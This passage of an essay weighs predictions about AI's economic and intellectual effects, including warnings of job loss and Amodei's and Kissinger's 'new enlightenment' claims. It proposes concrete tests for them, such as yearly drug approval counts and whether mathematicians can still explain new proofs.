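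If AI can do most office tasks in 2030 but unemployment is around 5% and few people have left the workforce, his warning will have been a poor guide, even though he said only "could". It would be more useful with a probability. A 5% chance would be a reason to prepare better unemployment insurance, and a 60% chance would be a reason to rethink how people earn a living.

The prediction of a new enlightenment deserves less weight. Its supporters mean such different things by it that almost any good news about AI could seem to confirm it. Leyden gives dates, but he expects new political institutions by 2100, which is probably too late for anyone hearing the prediction now to check it. Amodei's version has the clearest condition, since his five to ten years begin only when powerful AI arrives, but people could argue for years about whether it has. Nobody has a track record of predicting historical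 eras. The 18th-century thinkers who said they were living in an age of enlightenment were describing their own time.

Parts of the promise could still become testable forecasts. The US approves roughly 50 new drugs a year. If Amodei is right that AI will speed up biology about tenfold, approvals should rise far above that within ten years of powerful AI, and a figure still near 50 would count against him. A test of enlightenment in Kissinger's sense would have to measure understanding. Each year, researchers could take a random sample of important new proofs and ask mathematicians to explain the main idea of each. If the number of proofs rose sharply while the share that anyone could explain kept falling, that would count against the promise.
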